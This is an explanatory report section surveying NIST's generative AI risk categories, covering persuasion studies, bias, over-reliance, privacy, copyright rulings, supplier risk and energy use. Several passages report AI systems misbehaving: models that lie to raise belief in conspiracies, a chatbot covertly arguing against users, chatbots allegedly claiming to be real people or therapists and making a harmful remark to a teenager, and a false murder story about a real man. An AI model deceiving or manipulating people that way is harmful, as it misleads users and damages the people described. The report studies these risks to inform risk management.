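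Much of the new evidence concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

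The AI was more persuasive largely because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought the other side had lied or made things up. This is the most worrying result for category 8 because it means audiences can't be relied on to filter out confabulations.

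In another of the experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser. In the opinion experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later.

Unlike paid study participants, most people using a chatbot have not agreed to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.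 Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

The results are compatible because AI is very persuasive when people engage with its arguments, but they seldom do so unprompted. Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That seems right for everyday chatbots, but the chatbot in their study opposed whatever each person already believed, so it pushed people in different directions. A popular assistant with a consistent slant would push everyone the same way, and even a one-point shift could then matter in a close election.

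Political campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 midterms, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. There is some reason to expect an effect. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued in November that there was no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world.

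Persuasion is disinformation only if the content misleads. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information sharply weakened the case for the conspiracy, so people who deploy a model can take this easy precaution.

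Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. Debunking the conspiracy greatly improved the posts, while promoting it had little effect. At least in that setting, people who had acquired a false belief did not readily spread it to others, which would be the step from category 2 (confabulation) to category 8 (information integrity).

### Harmful Bias or Homogenization (category 6)

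Category 6 covers stereotyped output, unequal performance across groups or languages, and overly uniform output. These problems usually become visible only across many outputs. For example, it takes many pictures of judges to see that hardly any of them are women. NIST reports that image generators underrepresented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when asked for pictures of CEOs, doctors, lawyers and judges. Some had trouble producing images that contradicted the stereotype even when prompted to.

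A system can also perform worse for some groups than for others, even if it never produces a stereotype. For example, a chatbot might give good medical answers in English and poor ones in Swahili. The danger grows if Swahili speakers assume that the system works as well for them as for everyone else.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomised identities. The models favoured women and marked down Black men with comparable qualifications, enough to change a candidate's chance of being hired by an estimated one to three percentage points. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Most larger models lean slightly to the left politically on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), an overview of research on chatbots.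 NIST doesn't mention political slant, although the "societal" biases in its definition could include it.

Better training data would not remove all of this bias. As NIST argued in a 2022 report on AI bias, much of it comes from people and institutions. A CV-screening model trained on an accurate record of past hiring would learn any discrimination in that record.

### Compared with what?

In footnote 8 of the Profile, NIST points out that calling something a harm presumes a baseline situation that the AI system has made worse. If the complaint is that a system serves one group worse than another, people can reasonably disagree about the baseline.

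If a medical chatbot is right 95 percent of the time in English and 80 percent of the time in Swahili, it serves Swahili speakers worse than English speakers. Swahili speakers may still be better off than they would be with no medical advice, but they are worse off if the chatbot replaces a nurse who was right 90 percent of the time.

NIST deals with this by highlighting examples in which someone ends up worse off than if there had been no AI system. That standard makes the harm easier to agree on, but some of NIST's own examples don't clearly meet it. Image generators underrepresent women in pictures of chief executives, for instance, but stock photographs did so long before them. The standard also doesn't account for competition. If AI tutoring helps English-speaking students a lot and others only a little, everyone learns more, but the second group may still lose university places to the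 first. An organisation measuring bias should therefore state which baseline it used, or its results will be hard to compare with anyone else's.

### Sameness and model collapse

NIST is concerned with output that is more uniform than it should be, such as a repetitive visual style. Some uniformity is desirable, since every model should give the same answer to a sum. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found excessive uniformity both within single models and across models from different companies. When 25 models each wrote a metaphor about time 50 times, most of the 1,250 answers fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

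Uniform output does little harm when it only makes metaphors dull, but it could do a lot in hiring or lending. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's system can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same underlying model, the other systems may make the same mistake. NIST calls this an algorithmic monoculture and describes foundation models as potential "bottlenecks" whose faults carry over to everything built on them.

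Uniform output can also degrade later models through a process called model collapse, which NIST says can occur when training relies too heavily on synthetic data (data generated by other models). Rare material disappears first, and over several generations the common material takes over. For example, a dialect word might appear in one document in a thousand, and a model might reproduce it at exactly that rate. If a developer trains the next model on 1,000 of those generated documents, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the word. In that case the new model can't learn it, and neither can any model trained only on the new model's output.

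The same logic applies to real training sets, which are far larger but also contain far rarer things. Developers can prevent this kind of loss by keeping the original human-written documents in the training data, so that the rare word stays available to every generation, as long as they can tell which documents people wrote. The nurse's wrong dose could also get back into the system, since a later model may train on the leaflet.

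### Human-AI Configuration (category 7)

Category 7, Human-AI Configuration, covers problems that can arise from how people and AI systems work together. NIST's definition lists inappropriately treating a system as human, algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance and emotional entanglement.

Automation bias can get worse as systems become more accurate. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 100 answers, and its users, who know it is unreliable, catch all but one. If a more accurate system makes only two errors in 100 but its users have stopped checking, they miss both, one more than before.

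Algorithmic aversion is the opposite mistake of distrusting a useful system without good reason. It deprives experts, and their patients or clients, of the system's benefits. The two mistakes call for conflicting remedies, because a warning strong enough to stop careless users may also put off those who would gain from the system. A reliable sign of which answers need checking helps in both cases, which is another argument for models that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong.

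People's own sense of trust is a poor guide to whether an AI's output is accurate. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants whose model promoted a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than did those whose model debunked one. They also reported greater trust in AI.

NIST says in a single cautious sentence that emotional entanglement "could lead to negative psychological impacts". Lawsuits against Character.AI, a service on which people talk to chatbots that play characters, have since alleged specific harms. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intense conversation with a chatbot modelled on a television character. She alleged that he had become dependent on it and that the service had passed its chatbots off as real people, including a licensed psychotherapist.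 A suit filed in Texas that December alleged that when a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot told him it could understand why some children kill their parents.

The alleged message in the Texas case fits category 3 because it would be dangerous no matter who received it. Garcia's case is harder to place because it spans several categories. Any encouragement of self-harm belongs in category 3, and a chatbot's false claim to be a therapist is a confabulation. But her central allegation concerns dependence that built up over months. That belongs in category 7, because a filter that blocked every message about self-harm would not have removed the dependence.

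The judge made a similar distinction in May 2025, when she let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This restricted who could use the service and how, rather than filtering particular messages. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

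These cases suggest that category 7 covers both harms and causes of other harms. Over-reliance is mainly a cause. The nurse's trust in the chatbot harms no one until the chatbot gives a wrong answer, and NIST says that automation bias can worsen the risks of confabulation and bias. Aversion is also a cause, because it leads people to miss benefits. Emotional entanglement can be a harm in itself. A teenager who withdraws from family and friends to talk to a chatbot has already lost something, even if every message is accurate and polite.

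Mixing risks in a model's output with risks in how people use it affects how organisations count and test. If someone logs a wrong dose under both confabulation (category 2) and human-AI configuration (category 7), the two entries describe one injury with two causes. Testers can look for confabulation by running a model on its own, but to find over-reliance or dependence they have to study the people who use it. For dependence, this takes weeks or months.

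## Personal data, intellectual property, suppliers and the environment

NIST's other four categories concern the personal data (category 4), other people's creative and confidential work (category 10) and suppliers' components (category 12) that go into an AI system, and the energy and water it uses (category 5).

### Data Privacy (category 4)

NIST defines the data privacy risk as the leakage or unauthorised use, disclosure or de-anonymisation of personal or sensitive data, such as health records, locations and biometrics. De-anonymisation means identifying someone from data that doesn't name them. What counts as sensitive depends on the context, and NIST's examples include political opinions, sex life and criminal convictions.

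A generative AI model can harm people's privacy before it produces any output, because its training data may include personal information. Most developers don't disclose their sources, so people can't object to a use they don't know about. For example, someone who described an illness on a patients' forum in 2012 to get advice never agreed to have the post used to build a commercial product.

A trained model can also repeat personal data that it has memorized. Memorization is a side effect of training a model to predict text, since remembering a passage is one way to predict it. NIST's main evidence is an experiment by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* explains that they tested OpenAI's GPT-2 to limit harm, because the model was public and its training data came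 from public sources.

The researchers generated 600,000 samples of about 200 words each and selected 1,800 that seemed likely to contain memorized text. Of these, 604 included text copied word for word from the training data, according to the account quoted in *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2* (Schneier, 2021). That is a third of the selected samples but only 0.1 percent of the total. The true share could be higher, because nobody inspected the other 598,200. Larger models proved more vulnerable than smaller ones, and GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, is tiny by current standards.

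In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, had memorized a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. It had not memorized most of the books they tested. This result is stronger evidence of a copyright problem than of a privacy problem, because famous books appear online many times and a private person's phone number usually doesn't. But NIST warns that models can memorize even data that appears in only a few training samples.

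Inference is different because the model works out personal details that nobody gave it. In a 2023 study that NIST cites, Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models posts by Reddit users and asked for attributes such as the writers' location and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. In February 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported that language models could match pseudonymous accounts to real people at scale, a task that would take a human investigator hours per person. Deleting someone's records from the training data wouldn't prevent these inferences, because the clues are in the posts that the user gives the model.

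Models also generate false claims about real people. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his sons. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. This is a confabulation, but it harms the person described more than the user. A notice that chatbots make mistakes may protect the person asking, but it does little for Holmen if a neighbour believes the answer.

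None of these harms requires a break-in. If a model gives out a stranger's address in reply to an innocent question, the case belongs only under Data Privacy (category 4). If an intruder copies a company's stored chats, it also belongs under Information Security (category 9), because someone got past a security control. An attacker who deliberately extracts memorized data may use only the ordinary chat window. NIST discusses this under Data Privacy, but its definition of Information Security covers the confidentiality of training data, so both categories apply. The distinction affects the remedy, because better passwords would stop some intruders but wouldn't remove an address that a model has memorized.

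### Intellectual Property (category 10)

*Does GPT-2 know your phone number* (AIhub, 2021) points out that memorization can also infringe copyright. Suppose a model reproduces a page of a memoir in which a woman describes her brother's addiction. She and her publisher may have a copyright claim, while her brother has lost some of his privacy. A licence from the publisher would settle the copyright problem but not the privacy problem. The same is true of a paraphrase, because copyright protects the memoir's wording and not the facts in it.

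Category 10 covers the unauthorised production or copying of copyrighted, trademarked or licensed content, the exposure of trade secrets, and plagiarism. Copyright questions arise when a developer copies works to train a model, and again because the model may later copy those works in its output. A company could win a case over training and still lose one over output.

Most of the US rulings so far concern whether training is fair use. Judges weigh several factors, including whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the original's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the question within days of each other. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* analysed the training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books in a central library.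 He held that the training was fair use and that keeping the pirated library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, and he suggested that others could win with a better case.

Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. But the judge had already found the training itself lawful, so the settlement is a better guide to the cost of pirating books.

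On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the judgment against Ross Intelligence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a startup, had developed an AI search tool using material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a case. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use.

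Observers read the decision differently. Mills reports that training is not fair use where a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging, which would threaten many developers because publishers now sell such licences. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a group that represents copyright holders, Madigan (2026) also expects the reasoning to spread. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross was also building a rival to the product it had copied from, whereas a general chatbot is a less obvious substitute for a novel.

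The licensing argument is also weak because anyone who copies without permission could have paid for it, so counting the missing fee as market harm risks assuming that the copier owed one. Both San Francisco judges rejected the argument in 2025. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that US courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work by 5 November 2026. The rulings also offer little guidance on copying in output, since the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Anthropic's model had given users copies of their books.

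The law protects trade secrets only while their owners take reasonable steps to keep them secret. In 2023 Samsung restricted its staff's use of chatbots after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. A filter that blocks only word-for-word copying would not contain such a leak, because an accurate paraphrase can reveal a manufacturing process.

NIST also mentions the imitation of a person's voice or likeness, but only in its discussion of category 10, not in the definition. Copyright is poorly suited to such imitation. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled on claims by two voice actors who said that a company called Lovo had cloned their voices. He held that copyright in a recording does not extend to a new recording that merely imitates the voice, but he let claims under New York's laws on the commercial use of a person's identity go ahead. A voice can also count as biometric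 data, in which case category 4 applies, and a scammer's use of a cloned voice to impersonate someone falls under Information Integrity (category 8).

### Value Chain and Component Integration (category 12)

A value chain is the series of suppliers whose work ends up in a product. Category 12 covers outside components that an organisation can't inspect or trace, poor vetting of suppliers, and anything else that makes it harder for users to know what is in the product or who is responsible for it.

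Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines. It pays one company for access to a model, adapts it with a second company's dataset of medical questions and answers, and uses a free software library to look up each patient's prescriptions. The chatbot then tells a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, that ibuprofen is safe for her, when the combination can cause serious bleeding.

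The model may have been trained on bad advice from the web, the dataset may contain a wrong answer, or the library may have fetched another patient's record. Each supplier could test its own part and find nothing wrong, because some faults appear only when the parts are combined. For example, the dataset might list the drug under a brand name while the library supplies its generic name, so the model does not apply the warning to the patient.

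The hospital could replace one component at a time and ask the question again. That works only if the hospital can reproduce the error, and language models often give different answers to the same question. The model's supplier may also have changed or withdrawn the version that gave the answer. The hospital can't inspect the training data, and the test it used to choose the model may have been unreliable, since NIST notes that common test datasets contain wrongly labelled answers.

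Software libraries are also a risk in practice. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library developers use to connect their software to language models. The code stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project used to check its own work. A hospital could have vetted LiteLLM without learning that the project relied on Trivy.

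Category 12 describes a source of harm, so it overlaps with most of the others. The ibuprofen answer is also a confabulation, the wrong patient's record is also a privacy loss, and the stolen keys are also a security breach. Data poisoning belongs to both categories 9 and 12 if the poisoned data came from a supplier. Tagging an incident with both categories is worthwhile because the other category describes the harm and category 12 helps identify who has to fix it.

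NIST's suggested actions rely heavily on contracts. NIST advises organisations to assign liability for incidents clearly, require suppliers to report serious ones, and secure the right to evaluate suppliers' processes. A large hospital group may get such terms from a leading AI company, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the standard ones. The clinic's best protection is the fallback NIST recommends, which can be as simple as having a pharmacist answer the phone if the AI fails. A search of the Profile by category 12 would miss the actions on the right to evaluate suppliers (GV-6.1-006) and on fallbacks (GV-6.2-006), which have only the Information Integrity tag.

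### Environmental Impacts (category 5)

Category 5 covers harm to ecosystems from the computing power used to train and run generative AI. Unlike most of the other harms, this one occurs even when a system works perfectly.

NIST estimates that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between New York and San Francisco. The estimate comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The only entry in the paper's emissions table that could produce this figure is 626,155 pounds of CO2e, which counts all greenhouse gases as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Strubell et al. put one passenger's round trip at 1,984 pounds, so the total equals about 316 such trips.

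But the 626,155 pounds are for a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many model designs to find a better one. A single training run of the larger of the paper's two standard Transformer models emitted an estimated 192 pounds, about a tenth of one passenger's trip. NIST also wrote "flights" where the source's figure is per passenger. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a whole plane's round trip emits about 180 tonnes. The entire search, at 284 tonnes, is therefore equivalent to fewer than two flights.

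The estimate for the search was much too high. Google had run the search, and Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated its emissions as 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Strubell's team had assumed that the search tested designs on the full-size task, but it had used a smaller substitute task. Google's hardware and data centre were also more efficient than the averages in the original estimate.

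*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, confirms that the press had misread the search as ordinary training. It adds that newer language models emit far more than the disputed figure. The table converts each amount into passenger round trips at the 2019 paper's rate of 0.9 tonnes per trip.

| Activity | Tonnes of CO2e | Passenger round trips | Source |
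|---|---|---|---|
| Training one large Transformer once | 0.09 | 0.1 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Architecture search, first estimate | 284 | 316 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Architecture search, recalculated | 3.2 | 4 | Patterson and colleagues |
| Training GPT-3 | 552 | 610 | Patterson and colleagues |
| Training the Gemma models | 1,248 | 1,400 | Luccioni and colleagues |
| Training the Llama 3 models | 11,390 | 12,700 | Luccioni and colleagues |

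NIST therefore misreported its source. But if "flights" means passenger trips, its figure was too low for the largest models of 2024. The last two rows cover families of models, though the figure for GPT-3 alone exceeds 300 trips.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of a model's full development. It covers Olmo 3, a family of fairly small open models. Developing them used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours of electricity, emitted 4,251 tonnes of CO2e and consumed about 15.9 million litres of water. The final training runs emitted only 647 tonnes, while experiments, failed runs and other development work emitted 2,757 tonnes, so a developer that reports only its final runs leaves out most of the impact. The data centre's cooling system recirculates its water, so all the water used in operation went to generating electricity.

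Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increase energy use. After the shared stages of training, the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model needed 17 times as much energy as the instruction-following version, mainly because it had to generate many long practice answers.

A single text prompt has very little environmental impact. The median text prompt to Google's Gemini app in May 2025 emitted 0.03 grams of CO2e and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). Total emissions per prompt had fallen 44-fold in a year. The carbon figure is low partly because Google's method credits the company for buying clean energy. The median for text prompts is also a poor guide to the impact of heavier uses.

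Those heavier uses may matter most. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text reply. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent in 2025.

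NIST wrote in 2024 that there was no agreed method for estimating generative AI's environmental impacts. The following year, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, reported that the data still had large gaps and that standards were in their early stages (ITU, 2025). A technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), surveyed possible metrics without prescribing a method. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, then agreed on a way to measure carbon alone, with separate scores for those who build a model and those who use it (*SCI for AI Specification Ratified*).

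The closest thing to an agreed method is now ITU's *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems*, which it approved on 6 February 2026. The guidelines cover a system's whole life cycle, and the European standards body ETSI has an identical text. However, they are voluntary and of little use without data. Luccioni and colleagues found that 84 percent of traffic in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, went to models whose developers had disclosed no information that could be used to estimate the models' environmental impact.
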